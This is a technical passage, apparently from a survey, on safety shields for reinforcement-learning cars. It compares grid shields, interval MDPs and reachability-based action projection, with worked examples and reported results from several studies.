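In the left turn that Bouton and colleagues solved by value iteration, the other car arrives on the cross street from the left or the right and goes straight on or turns. The pedestrian can use any of three crosswalks. The other driver follows fixed rules, with a random change of up to 1 m/s² added to the acceleration at each step. If there is no other car or no pedestrian, a new one appears at the next step with probability 0.7, so the junction is busy. The shield is also given the other car's route, which is a generous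 assumption because real drivers can turn without signalling.

The grid cells measured 2 m by 1 m/s for the pedestrian and 2 m by 2 m/s for the vehicles. The simulated road users moved continuously, so their states usually lay between grid points, and the shield interpolated by taking a weighted average of the values at the surrounding points. In the icy example, the failure probability of braking from 8 m/s is 0.109 at a gap of 14 m and 0.0199 at 16 m, so interpolation gives about 0.064 at 15 m, where the correct value is still 0.109. Bouton and colleagues suggest compensating for such errors with a stricter threshold.

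With the shield's risk limit at 0.0001, Bouton and colleagues compared four drivers over 10,000 simulated runs per scenario. The two learned policies came from deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns the Q function. Each network had three layers of 32 units and trained for a million steps. This table gives the collision rate and the average number of time steps needed to complete the turn:

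| Driver | Pedestrian only | Other car only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0%, 77.1 steps | 0%, 76.3 steps | 0%, 87.3 steps |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 41.8 steps | 2.18%, 26.6 steps | 3.62%, 42.1 steps |
| Reinforcement learning, no shield | 0.63%, 22.7 steps | 0.20%, 14.8 steps | 0.96%, 22.2 steps |
| Reinforcement learning with the shield | 0%, 17.2 steps | 0%, 22.4 steps | 0%, 28.5 steps |

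With both the other car and the pedestrian present, the hand-written rules caused 362 collisions, the unshielded policy 96 and the shielded policy none. A later section discusses what can be concluded statistically from 10,000 runs without a collision. The shielded car took about 28% longer than the unshielded one with both road users present, and about 52% longer with only the other car. With only the pedestrian it was 24% faster, possibly because the shielded policy only had to learn to arrive quickly, while the unshielded one also had to learn to avoid the pedestrian.

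Bouton and colleagues conclude that both learned policies beat the hand-written rules on safety and speed, but in their own results for the pedestrian-only scenario, the unshielded policy had more than twelve times as many collisions as the rules. The rules are also an undemanding baseline, because they resemble those that the other simulated driver follows and nobody had optimised them. The comparison between the two learned policies is more informative. No penalty setting that Bouton and colleagues tried gave the unshielded policy the shielded policy's combination of safety and speed.

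### How the table grows

A joint table for the left turn would have about 23.5 million states. Storing an 8-byte number for each of four actions in every state would take about 750 MB, which a laptop can hold. A second pedestrian, with 145 possible states, would bring the table to 3.4 billion states and about 109 GB. Halving the cell width in both position and speed would multiply each road user's states by about 4 and the size of the original joint table by about 64.

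Delayed sensors enlarge the table too. If the shield's traffic data is a moment old, the shield must account for the actions its own car has taken since, so each step of delay multiplies the number of states by the number of actions. In the Carla experiment, where the car had three actions, a delay of 1.5 seconds increased the computing time from 1.5 to 167 seconds.

Bouton and colleagues instead used two separate tables, one with only the other car (161,772 states) and one with only the pedestrian (29,580 states). Together, the two tables have less than 1% as many states as the joint state space.

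They acknowledge that splitting the problem ignores how the other two road users affect each other. In their model, the other driver yields to a crossing pedestrian, so a joint shield could predict that the other car is about to stop and allow its own car to turn in front of it. The split shield can't make this prediction because neither of its tables includes both the driver and the pedestrian.

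Splitting can make the shield less safe as well as slower. Each table is computed as if the car will afterwards do whatever is safest for one road user, but that action may be dangerous for the other. Suppose the car is about to cross the lane of an approaching vehicle, and a pedestrian may step onto the crosswalk just beyond that lane. The failure probability in the vehicle table can be 0, because the car can drive on and clear the lane in time. It can also be 0 in the pedestrian table, because the car can stop before the crosswalk. But if the car stops there, its rear is still in the lane, so once it has started to cross, it may be unable to avoid both the vehicle and the pedestrian.

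Bouton and colleagues state that their fallback, hard braking, is always safe in their scenario. In the example above, hard braking would leave the car stopped in the lane.

Jansen and colleagues also compute the risk from each opponent separately, but then combine the risks using the inclusion–exclusion principle. For two independent risks of 0.8%, the chance that at least one occurs is 0.8% + 0.8% − 0.0064%, or about 1.59%. With a limit of 1%, the action would pass two separate checks but fail a check on the combined risk. This method accounts for how risks add up, but it doesn't help with conflicting escape routes, because each risk is still calculated assuming the best response to that opponent alone.

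### One shield per pedestrian in a car park

Cano Córdoba used the split approach for a car that parks itself. The car follows a planned path, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning operates the pedals and the steering wheel. The program starts a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian. The car carries out a pedal command only if all the shields allow it, and the shields do not restrict the steering. Cano Córdoba notes in the thesis that the shields might have no safe action in common, for instance if the car had to accelerate to avoid one pedestrian and brake to avoid another. This never happened in the experiments, where the car was slow enough that braking hard was typically safe.

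The cells were again 2 m by 2 m/s. Cano Córdoba had no equations for the car, only a detailed simulation of a real vehicle that could be run but not inspected, and so estimated the probabilities from 100 trial runs for each combination of 11 speeds and 7 pedal positions. The speed and pedal position varied slightly between runs to cover the whole range that each cell represents. This widened the set of possible next speeds in the model and so allowed for some of the discretisation error. For the distance covered, the model instead uses a single fitted value for each cell and action, rounded to the grid. It can therefore miss an error of up to a metre per step, which is large for a car park.

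The pedestrian model is crude because the pedestrian's velocity at each step is random and independent of the previous one. The spread of velocities is largest for children, smaller for adults and smallest for the elderly. The shield therefore cannot distinguish a pedestrian walking steadily towards the car's path from one walking away.

The rule for permitting actions is relative, but it works better for a car than the relative rule of Jansen and colleagues. It compares probabilities of staying safe, and permits an action if

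(safety probability of the action) ≥ λ × (safety probability of the safest action).

Suppose λ is 0.99. On an open road, where the safest action has a failure probability of 0, the rule permits any action with a failure probability of up to 0.01. In an emergency where the safest action has a failure probability of 0.20, the limit rises to 0.208. The rule of Jansen and colleagues with δ = 0.5 would permit up to 0.40 in the same emergency.

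Cano Córdoba compared the shield with automatic emergency braking, which acts when the estimated time to a collision becomes too short. The test used 20 random arrangements of pedestrians, each lasting 20 seconds. These are the averages:

| Measure | Emergency braking only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |
| Time with emergency braking active | 19% | 8% | – |
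| Brake pedal use (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Average acceleration | 0.49 m/s² | 0.44 m/s² | 0.36 m/s² |
| Jerk (change in acceleration) | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |

The shielded car drove more smoothly than the car with emergency braking and kept about the same distance from pedestrians. However, the results varied a lot between arrangements. The standard deviation of jerk was 0.80 with emergency braking and 0.65 with the shield, while the averages differed by only 0.35. Using both systems together led to more braking than using either one alone, which Cano Córdoba takes as a sign of excessive caution. The study offers some evidence that a shield is more comfortable than emergency braking, but it did not report collisions, so it offers no evidence that a shield is safer.

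### Shields for motorway driving

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, computed grid shields for a simple motorway simulator. The car can change lanes, accelerate, brake or do nothing, and the shield must keep it at least 20 m from other vehicles in its lane. The risk limit is 0 over an unlimited future. They varied the number of lanes and whether the car can change its speed, and computed everything on a laptop:

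| Motorway | Entries in the shield's table | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 0.1 s |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 0.7 s |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | under 2.7 s |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 50 s |

Variable speed alone makes the table about 10 times as large, and a third lane with another vehicle in it makes it about 23 times as large. Both changes together make it about 650 times as large, nearly three times the product of the separate effects. One reason is that in the largest version the shield's state must also include the previous action, because the simulator's speed after a lane change depends on it.

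A table of this size is easy to store and compresses well. Rieder and colleagues turned the largest one into a decision tree with 555 nodes that permits exactly the same actions. The tree saves memory in the car, but the computer still has to build the full table first, so compression doesn't make a larger traffic scene easier to solve.

Rieder and colleagues also trained policies under these shields. In the three-lane version with variable speed, the shielded car crashed a few times during training, even though the risk limit was 0. They attribute the crashes to small differences between the shield's model and the simulator.

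## How grid error changes the rate of unsafe trajectories

Discretisation error can let a car with a grid shield crash even when the traffic model is perfect. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe states, marking it safe can raise the rate of unsafe trajectories, while marking it unsafe makes the car drive more slowly or stop. Smaller cells reduce both errors, but the number of cells soon becomes unmanageable.

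### Which way the error points

For the earlier cell, with gaps of 10 to 12 m to the lorry and speeds of 8 to 10 m/s, judging by the worst corner (10 m and 10 m/s) is too cautious and judging by the centre is too lax. Judging by the corner with the lowest values, 10 m and 8 m/s, is also too lax. A car there needs only 8 m to stop, so the whole cell counts as safe, but a car in the same cell that is 10.5 m from the lorry at 9.9 m/s needs 12.25 m and hits it.

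Hard braking is the best option anywhere in this cell, so wrongly labeling the cell safe causes harm one step earlier, when the shield lets a car hold its speed as it approaches. Some of the cars that then arrive in the cell cannot stop in time.

The car's *spare distance* is the gap minus the stopping distance. Within this cell, it ranges from −2.5 m in the worst corner to 4 m in the best. Of this 6.5 m range, 2 m comes from variation in the gap and 4.5 m from variation in speed. Using cells of 0.5 m by 0.5 m/s reduces the range to about 1.7 m but requires 16 times as many, or 256 times as many if the grid has four dimensions, such as the positions and speeds of two vehicles.

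The next table shows how often each way of judging a cell is wrong about hard braking, if every state in the original cell is equally likely:

| State used to judge the cell | Wrongly allowed, large cell | Wrongly blocked, large cell | Wrongly allowed, small cells | Wrongly blocked, small cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest gap and speed | 31% | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| Centre | 31% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Worst corner | 0% | 69% | 0% | 19% |

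Suppose a policy always drives on as far as the shield permits, so that the car is equally likely to arrive in any permitted state in this region. If the shield classifies each cell by its centre, 31% of these runs end in a crash with the large cells and about 5% with the small ones. If it classifies each cell by its worst corner, no runs crash with either size. For safety, the rule therefore matters more than the cell size, which mainly determines how much a cautious rule needlessly restricts the car.

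The cost rises with speed. Between 28 and 30 m/s, a cell of the same size covers a 16.5 m range of spare distance.

An engineer can also judge the cell by its centre but add a margin. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) tightens the safety constraints so that whenever the centre meets the tightened constraints, every state in the cell meets the original ones. In the lorry example, the centre would need about 3.4 m of spare distance but has only 0.9 m, so the cell fails, as it does when judged by its worst corner.

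Over several steps, the equivalent of the worst corner is an *over-approximation*. This is a list of next cells that includes every cell the car could reach from anywhere in its current cell, and perhaps others. Brorholt and colleagues prove that if the list is complete and the shield keeps the car in safe cells, the real car is safe too. If the list is incomplete, a guarantee that holds for the cells may not hold for the car. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) computes a shield for an aircraft by sorting its states into bins, and states its guarantee for the bins. That guarantee applies to the aircraft only if the computed transitions account for every state inside each bin.

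### How caution spreads

An over-approximation prevents wrongly allowed actions, but it can also block every action. Suppose the grid for the lorry has cells of 2 m by 2 m/s, so the slowest row covers speeds from 0 up to 2 m/s. A car 0.1 m from the lorry at 1.9 m/s can't stop in time, so the cell with gaps below 2 m is unsafe. In the next cell, a car at 2 m and 1.9 m/s rolls 0.45 m while it brakes and stops inside the unsafe cell. Its other actions take it even closer to the lorry. The deletion algorithm therefore removes this cell too, and then every other cell in the row for the same reason. Since a car that keeps braking always ends up in the slowest row, the algorithm removes the faster rows as well. The finished shield blocks every action, even for a car parked 100 m from the lorry.

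A real car would stop after the first 0.45 m instead of creeping forward like this. But the grid records only that the car is in the slowest row, so at the next step the calculation again allows for a speed of 1.9 m/s. Adding a separate cell for a stationary car helps because the car then stays where it is, whereas with smaller cells, a car at the near edge of any cell can still roll into the next one.

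*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* gives a similar example, in which an object circles an obstacle at the centre of a square. Every circle outside the obstacle is safe. But on a four-by-four grid, each cell contains a state that leads to an unsafe cell, so the algorithm deletes all 16. A finer grid could still produce a shield in this example.

When the safe set is empty, the engineer knows that something is wrong. A shield that is only somewhat too cautious is harder to notice, because the car seems to be driving timidly.

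### Interpolating between grid points

Bouton and colleagues use a weighted average of the values at the surrounding grid points instead of one result for the whole cell. When the required probability of success is very high, this is nearly as cautious as using the worst corner. For example, a cell might have corners at gaps of 12 and 14 m and speeds of 8 and 10 m/s. Hard braking fails only at the corner with 12 m and 10 m/s, where the car needs 12.5 m to stop. For a car at 13.9 m and 8.1 m/s, this corner has a weight of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the average probability of success is 0.9975. Their shield requires 0.9999, so it would block hard braking even though the car would stop with 5.7 m to spare. With that threshold, the shield blocks any action that is sure to fail at a corner whose weight exceeds 0.0001.

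With a looser limit, interpolation can cause the opposite error. In the earlier icy-road example, the interpolated failure probability at a gap of 15 m was 0.064, while the true value was 0.109. A shield with a risk limit of 0.08 would wrongly allow braking there. Interpolation can also miss a danger if the unsafe states form a strip narrower than the grid spacing. The surrounding grid points are then all safe, so the shield allows the action at any limit.

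Higher-order interpolation, which can follow a slope or curve within each grid cell, can help if the probabilities change smoothly. Soudjani and Abate (2015), in *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process*, report that it can give tighter error bounds with less computation than using a constant value in each cell. Their bounds assume that probability densities have no jumps, whereas the verdict for the lorry on a dry road switches abruptly from safe to unsafe.

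### What happens between two checks

Grid shields divide time as well as space. At 15 m/s, a car travels 7.5 m between checks half a second apart. Suppose the car is 5 m long and a pedestrian stands 1 m in front of it at one check. At the next check, the rear of the car is 1.5 m past the pedestrian, so a shield that tests for overlap only at the checks misses the collision. To catch it, the shield has to test the whole stretch of road the car covers between checks, or check at least every third of a second at this speed. The circling-object example has the same limitation, because its safety rule applies only at discrete moments.

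Long steps can also make a shield block actions wrongly. At 10 m/s, holding speed for one second requires a gap of 22.5 m. If the real car can change its action every tenth of a second, 13.5 m is enough, and a shield that plans in one-second steps intervenes 9 m too early.

Shorter time steps on the same grid can make the shield more cautious. Suppose the grid divides the gap to the lorry into 2 m cells and the car travels at 10 m/s, so it moves 1 m in a tenth of a second. If the gap is in the 20 to 22 m cell, one step can move it into the 18 to 20 m cell. A worst-case calculation assumes this happens at every step, so the car appears to approach the lorry at 20 m/s, twice the car's real speed. With one-second steps, the car moves exactly five cells and this error disappears. An engineer who shortens the time step therefore has to shrink the cells as well.

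### Sampling a few points per cell

Brorholt and colleagues find the cells reachable from a given cell by simulating each action from evenly spaced points inside it, as their later tool *Uppaal Coshy* also does. With *n* points per dimension, this takes n² simulations per action in two dimensions and n³ in three. If an outcome is partly random, they can also sample the random quantity, or use its worst value when they know it.

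Sampling errs towards allowing too much because the simulations can miss a reachable cell. Suppose a cell covers gaps of 40 to 42 m and speeds of 6 to 12 m/s, and the car holds its speed for one second. Simulations from the four corners end at gaps of 28, 30, 34 and 36 m. They miss the cell from 32 to 34 m, although a car that starts at 41 m and 8 m/s ends up there. With only the lorry ahead, this does no harm, because smaller gaps are more dangerous and the simulations reach those. But if a cyclist will be crossing the lane 33 m before the lorry, the missing cell may be the only one with a collision in it. A third sample point per dimension covers the missing cell, since a car that starts at 41 m and 9 m/s ends at 32 m.

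To find out how often this happens, Brorholt and colleagues simulated random actions from 100 million random states of a bouncing ball and counted how often the next cell was on the list. With cells no larger than 1 unit on each side, three points per dimension were enough for more than 99% accuracy. Adding points improved accuracy more than shrinking the cells did.

This alone doesn't show that the shield is safe, because a car makes many decisions per run and one missing cell could cause a crash. But most missing cells probably have the same verdict as their neighbours, so omitting them would change nothing. Running the shield is a more informative test.

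### The bouncing ball and the car-following problem

In the bouncing-ball problem, a player decides every tenth of a second whether to hit a ball. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 m above the ground, and the ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce. The shield must prevent the ball from coming to rest. The state has only two dimensions, height and speed, but the bounces make it hard to calculate where the ball can go.

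Brorholt and colleagues tested each shield with a player that chose at random, because a trained player might rarely propose anything unsafe and so hardly test the shield. They ran a million episodes. For comparison, they also computed the shield with JuliaReach, a program that produces a guaranteed over-approximation of the reachable states by following the ball in very short time steps:

| Cell size | How the next cells were found | Computing time | Result |
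|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | 2 points per dimension | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state judged unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

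With the larger cells, going from two to four points per dimension took 24 seconds longer and removed the unsafe runs. Halving the cell size instead also removed them, but took 15 minutes longer. JuliaReach took about 130 times as long as sampling with four points, and found no safe strategy with the larger cells. Its shield is guaranteed to be safe for the whole model, while the sampled shields have only passed a test. The guaranteed and sampled shields mostly agreed, though the guaranteed one was slightly more conservative.

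The random player makes the test harder by proposing many unsafe actions, but easier because nothing keeps it near the boundary between permitted and blocked actions, where wrongly allowed actions are most likely. In the car-following problem, the policy earns its reward by staying close to the vehicle ahead, so it might spend much of its time near that boundary. It therefore seems sensible to test a driving shield with both the policy it will supervise and a random one.

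In the car-following problem, the algorithm failed to find a shield when the grid cells were too large. The state consists of the two cars' speeds and the distance between them. With a cell size of 1 (about 190,000 cells), the algorithm classified the starting state as unsafe, so no safe strategy existed on that grid. With a cell size of 0.5 (about 1.5 million cells), it found a shield that had no unsafe runs in testing. The computing time rose from under 2 minutes to between 13 and 36 minutes, depending on the number of sample points.

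One test used a voltage converter, a circuit that must keep its output close to 15 V. With a cell size of 0.05, the algorithm found a shield when it used two sample points per dimension, but none when it used three or four. More points reveal more reachable cells, so the algorithm can rule out more actions as unsafe. With every transition included, that grid was evidently too cautious to allow any safe strategy, and two points produced a shield only because they missed some transitions. The shield had no unsafe runs in testing, but its success depended on the missed transitions happening to offset the grid's excess caution. With cells of 0.02 or 0.01, the algorithm found a shield for every number of points tested, which is a better reason for confidence in those shields.

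Wrongly blocked actions also affect how well the car drives, especially if its policy was trained without the shield. When Brorholt and colleagues added the car-following shield after training, it intervened 13.5 times per run on average. Choosing replacement actions to minimise interventions reduced that number to 11.4 but raised the driving cost by 3.7%. Choosing replacements with the lowest driving cost reduced the cost slightly but raised interventions to 17.4. Training the policy under the shield instead reduced the cost by 39%.

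### Bounding the error in advance

Instead of testing a finished shield, an engineer can calculate beforehand how far the grid's probabilities can be from the true ones. Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014), in *FAUST²*, use a bound that goes back to earlier work by Abate and others. For a system without a choice of actions, it is

error ≤ N × h × δ × V.

N is the number of steps, δ is the largest distance across a cell, and V is the volume of the state space. The steepness h measures how quickly the probability density of the next state changes as the current state changes. If the density changes slowly, all the states in a cell have similar futures, so using one state to represent them adds little error. If the actions are also continuous, the grid must divide them too, and the error per step becomes 2 × (h × δ + h′ × δ′) × V, where h′ and δ′ are the corresponding quantities for actions.

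The bound is valid but often very loose. Suppose only the gap matters, it ranges from 0 to 50 m, and random variation in the next gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m. The steepness is then at most 0.242 per square metre. Over 20 steps with 0.5 m cells, the bound is 20 × 0.242 × 0.5 × 50 = 121, which is uninformative because no probability can be wrong by more than 1. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would require cells about 0.04 mm wide, or 1.2 million cells for the gap alone. A shield with a risk limit of 0.0001 would need a bound well below that limit, so its cells would have to be at least 100 times smaller again.

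The bound gets worse as randomness decreases, because halving the standard deviation makes the density four times as steep. When the lorry is on a dry road, each action has exactly one outcome, so there is no density and the bound fails, even though this is the simplest case and ordinary arithmetic gives an exact answer.

The demonstrations by Soudjani and colleagues show similar limits. They regulate room temperature over three steps, with a permitted error of 0.5 in two dimensions and 12 in three. An error of 12 makes the grid coarse enough to display, but it guarantees nothing about a probability, which can't exceed 1.

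The paper also gives a tighter bound that uses the steepness between each pair of cells instead of the largest steepness anywhere. For the 50 m road, an error of 0.01 would then require cells of about 0.6 mm, or some 80,000 cells instead of 1.2 million. This is a large improvement for a single dimension, but a grid this fine is still far too fine for a traffic scene.

The bound also grows with the number of steps. Wooding and Lavaei (2024), in *IMPaCT*, point out that it becomes infinite when the number of steps is unlimited, so it cannot support a rule with no time limit, such as "never collide". They recommend building the error into the model itself.

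### Interval MDPs

An *interval MDP* gives each transition a lower and an upper probability, instead of the single probability in an ordinary MDP, to cover every state in the starting cell. For example, if braking leads to a crash with probability 0.001 from the far edge of a cell and 0.003 from the near edge, the interval MDP stores both numbers. To judge an action cautiously, the shield uses the probabilities within the intervals that are worst for the car, so the true failure probability cannot be higher than the computed one.

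The uncertainty accumulates from cell to cell. If the car passes through 100 such cells, the total risk is about 10% with the lower probability and 26% with the upper one. The upper figure assumes that the car is at the near edge of every cell, even if no real trajectory could put it there.

The calculation must also use the worst case within the interval, since using the best case would make the shield too lax. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) describes a method in which the same decision-maker picks both the action and the exact value inside each interval, although that value is really random. As a result, the method overestimates maximum probabilities and underestimates minimum ones. A shield's failure probability is a minimum over the car's actions, so this method would underestimate it. Wooding and Lavaei offer a pessimistic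 calculation that avoids this by having the car choose the action and an opponent choose the probabilities.

Their program also runs value iteration twice, once upwards from 0 and once downwards from 1, and stops when the two results meet, which removes the risk of stopping too early. But they note that over an unlimited future, the guaranteed range for the probability of safety is often 0 to 1, which is correct but useless.

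Interval MDPs lose some information about where the car can go. Suppose that with probability 0.2 a slippery patch carries the car into one of two neighbouring cells, depending on its exact starting state. For each cell, some starting states give the car no chance of entering it, so the lower bound on its probability is 0. The interval MDP then allows the car to enter neither cell, even though the true probability of entering one of them is at least 0.2. If the two cells are safe, the calculation can assign that probability to more dangerous cells instead.

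Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, reduce this loss with set-valued MDPs, which assign the probability of 0.2 to the pair as a whole and let an opponent choose between the two cells. They tested both models on simple wheeled robots that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The robot in the two-dimensional test had simple linear dynamics, while the one in the three-dimensional test also had friction and random disturbances to its steering. The table shows the guaranteed probability of success, averaged over 100 starting cells, and the success rate in simulation:

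| Test | Cells | Guaranteed, interval MDP | Guaranteed, set-valued MDP | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 901 | 64.5% | 92.3% | above 99% |
| Two dimensions | 5,626 | 95.7% | 98.4% | above 99% |
| Three dimensions, coarse noise model | 27,001 | 4.8% | 41.1% | 87–91% |
| Three dimensions, fine noise model | 27,001 | 47.9% | 70.7% | 88–91% |

The guarantees were always correct, and smaller cells improved them in two dimensions. In three dimensions, the improvement between the last two rows came from dividing the random disturbances more finely with the same number of cells, so refining only the cells would not address this source of error.

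The guarantees are still too weak for driving. Even the best one allows a failure rate of up to 1.6%, 160 times the risk limit in the left-turn experiment, although simulation suggests the real rate was far lower. A shield with a strict limit would therefore block many actions that are safe enough. The set-valued MDP was solved nearly four times as fast as the interval MDP on the largest two-dimensional grid, but it was slower in the last test, taking 24 minutes compared with 7.

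*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) gives another reason why the guarantees are weak. The standard construction ignores the system's structure, so it allows more combinations of probabilities than necessary.

### Changing the coordinates

Using the spare distance as a coordinate, as suggested earlier for the lorry, also stops the unsafe label from spreading from cell to cell. This is because, on a grid of spare distance and speed, a car under full braking stays in the same band of spare distance.

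To compute a shield this way, the program converts each cell from the new coordinates back to the original ones, works out where the action leads, and converts the result to the new coordinates. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* proves that this method preserves the safety guarantee, provided the transitions are complete, and tests it on three problems.

In the first example, a satellite circles among obstacles and collects rewards at changing destinations. Describing its position by angle and radius instead of x and y coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computing time from 2 minutes 41 seconds to 10 seconds. The new grid's shield also improved the score of a satellite trained in the original coordinates, from 0.79 with the old shield to 1.50. Without a shield, the satellite scored 1.12. The old shield had wrongly blocked a large area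 around the central obstacle, which probably explains part of the difference.

The savings were even larger for the bouncing ball when the grid used mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air, instead of height. The grid shrank from 520,000 cells to 650, and the computation took 1.3 seconds instead of the 19 minutes reported in 2023. The comparison is approximate because the grid sizes were chosen by inspecting plots until the shields looked similar. When the new grid used energy and height instead of energy and velocity, every cell became unsafe, because energy and height do not show whether the ball is rising or falling.

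The researchers had no suitable constant for the third problem, a pole balanced on a moving cart. They ran only three rounds of deletion on a coarse grid, which was enough to show the approximate shape of the boundary between actions. They then fitted a curve to the boundary and measured the pole's speed relative to that curve. The gain was smaller, from 900 cells to 400. This approach may still suit traffic better than the other two because it doesn't require finding a formula in advance. However, all three shields had only two dimensions, and fitting a curve is much easier than fitting a boundary that involves several road users.

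### Using uneven cells

Most cells in a grid are far from the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where a coarse classification is good enough. Of the 16 small cells in the first example of this section, eight are entirely safe, two are entirely unsafe, and six contain both safe and unsafe states. Halving the width of every cell again would give 64 cells, but splitting only the six mixed cells this way gives 34.

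The method of Soudjani and colleagues uses the same idea with probabilities. It starts with a coarse grid, calculates an error bound for each cell and splits the cells with the largest bounds until the overall bound is small enough. The resulting grid has fewer cells than a uniform grid of the same accuracy but usually takes longer to construct. *StocHy* (2019), another program for these calculations, extends this splitting to interval MDPs.

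A car's grid cells should cover the narrowest speed ranges at high speeds. Stopping distance changes by 14.5 m between 28 and 30 m/s, but by only 0.5 m between 0 and 2 m/s. A uniform grid fine enough for the motorway would have far more cells than it needs at walking pace.

Uneven cells slow the growth of the grid but don't stop it. In four dimensions, the boundary between safe and unsafe states is three-dimensional. Making the cells along it a quarter as wide multiplies their number by about 64, compared with 256 for a uniform grid.

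## Checking actions in continuous space while driving

A grid shield stores results for millions of situations, most of which the car will never meet. A shield can instead check only the car's current situation. At each decision, it calculates every position the car and the other road users could occupy over the next few moments. It allows the proposed action only if the car's positions never overlap with those of other road users and the car could still stop safely afterwards. This calculation is called *reachability analysis*, and the states a vehicle could be in at a given time form its *reachable set*.

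### From a proposed action to a verdict

Sensors and brakes are imprecise, so a single action leads to a range of possible positions. The shield first computes an over-approximation of this range for its own car. It does this for whole intervals of time, to catch the collisions described earlier that happen between checks. A car 4.5 m long travelling at 10 m/s moves 1 m in a tenth of a second, so it occupies 5.5 m of road during that interval. If its measured position could be wrong by 0.2 m in either direction, the shield has to reserve 5.9 m.

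Next, the shield calculates where every other road user could be, given limits on how hard they can brake, accelerate and steer. For example, if a driver can brake or accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the front of their vehicle could be anywhere within a 1.9 m stretch of road after 0.8 seconds. The shield then compares the sets interval by interval, and if none overlap, the action is safe for the period it has checked.

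Each additional pedestrian adds one set to this calculation but would multiply the size of a joint grid. However, the shield has to finish the calculation before the car needs its next action, while a grid shield only has to look up an answer.

### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

A shield that finds an action unsafe can replace it with the closest safe action, which is called *action projection*. For example, the car is 20 m from the stationary lorry at 10 m/s, and the policy proposes to hold its speed. The earlier shield had only four accelerations to choose from, so it braked at 2 m/s². If any acceleration *a* is possible for the next second, followed by braking at 4 m/s², the car stops in time if

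10 + a/2 + (10 + a)²/8 ≤ 20.

The first two terms are the distance covered in that second, and the third is the stopping distance from the new speed. The inequality holds for *a* below about −0.86, so braking at 0.87 m/s² is enough for now.

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, extend this idea to steering, imprecise sensors and moving traffic. They compute one reachable set for all available actions together, using polynomial zonotopes, which are shapes described by polynomials. Some of the variables represent the action, and others represent noise and calculation error. This lets the shield calculate which actions would make the reachable set overlap an obstacle, much as the inequality does for the lorry. The shield enlarges the obstacles to allow for the noise, then searches for the permitted action closest to the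 proposed one.

The search is harder than solving one inequality because there may be several ways around an obstacle. The car could brake behind a truck or pass it on the left, but an action halfway between the two might hit it. The solver therefore has to choose a side of each obstacle as well as an action, which can take very long in the worst case. To save time, the shield can replace the curved shapes with simpler, larger ones, but this blocks some safe actions.

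### The test on 2,000 traffic scenarios

Kochdumper and colleagues tested the shield on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a database of motion-planning problems for automated cars. They trained the driving policy without the shield and modelled the car on a BMW 320i. A program called SPOT calculated every position the other vehicles could reach while obeying the traffic rules. The shield planned 0.8 seconds ahead and replanned every 0.4 seconds.

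| Driver | Collisions | Goals reached | Average time to find the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 10 | 1,907 | – |
| With the shield | 0 | 1,925 | 0.043 s |
| With the shield, similar constraints merged | 0 | 1,924 | 0.035 s |

The shield prevented all ten collisions without making the car fail more often. Even if all ten avoided collisions became successes, at least eight more successes must have come from scenarios in which the unshielded car had neither crashed nor reached its goal. But the policy was already safe in 99.5% of the scenarios, so the test provides little evidence of how well the shield would work with a less safe policy.

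The 0.043 seconds cover only the search for the nearest safe action. Kochdumper and colleagues had computed and stored 60 reachable sets for the car beforehand. They needed so few because a car moves the same way wherever it is and whichever direction it faces. The program could shift and rotate a stored set to fit the current situation, so only differences in speed required separate sets. For systems without such symmetries, the number of stored sets grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the number of cells in a grid does.

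They also ran the shield on a model racing car 51 cm long, with a planning horizon of 2 seconds. The search took 0.14 seconds on average on the car's own computer. Without the shield, the policy drove into an obstacle, but with it the car went round the obstacle and reached the goal. The top speed was only 0.5 m/s, so the car covered at most 7 cm during an average search.

### Keeping a way out

A check that covers only the next 0.8 seconds misses some unavoidable collisions, such as the earlier one with the lorry 12 m ahead at 10 m/s. Kochdumper and colleagues acknowledge that their basic shield guarantees safety only up to its horizon. To extend the guarantee, they suggest adding a separate emergency planner or requiring every plan to end with the car stopped in a safe place.

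*Model predictive shielding* applies this requirement to every decision. The shield allows an action only if it can find a backup manoeuvre, usually braking to a stop, that would be safe after the action. If it finds none, the car carries out the backup it saved at the previous step. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which plans for road users hidden from view, uses this rule and explains why it works. If the car starts with a safe backup and the reachable sets leave nothing out, the car always has either a new safe backup or the old one.

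Suppose the car approaches the lorry at 10 m/s, the gap is 24 m, and the policy proposes holding speed for another second. The car would then be 14 m away and could stop in 12.5 m, so the shield accepts the action and saves the braking manoeuvre. A second later, the policy proposes the same action. It would leave the car 4 m from the lorry with no safe backup, so the shield rejects it, and the car carries out the saved manoeuvre and stops 1.5 m from the lorry.

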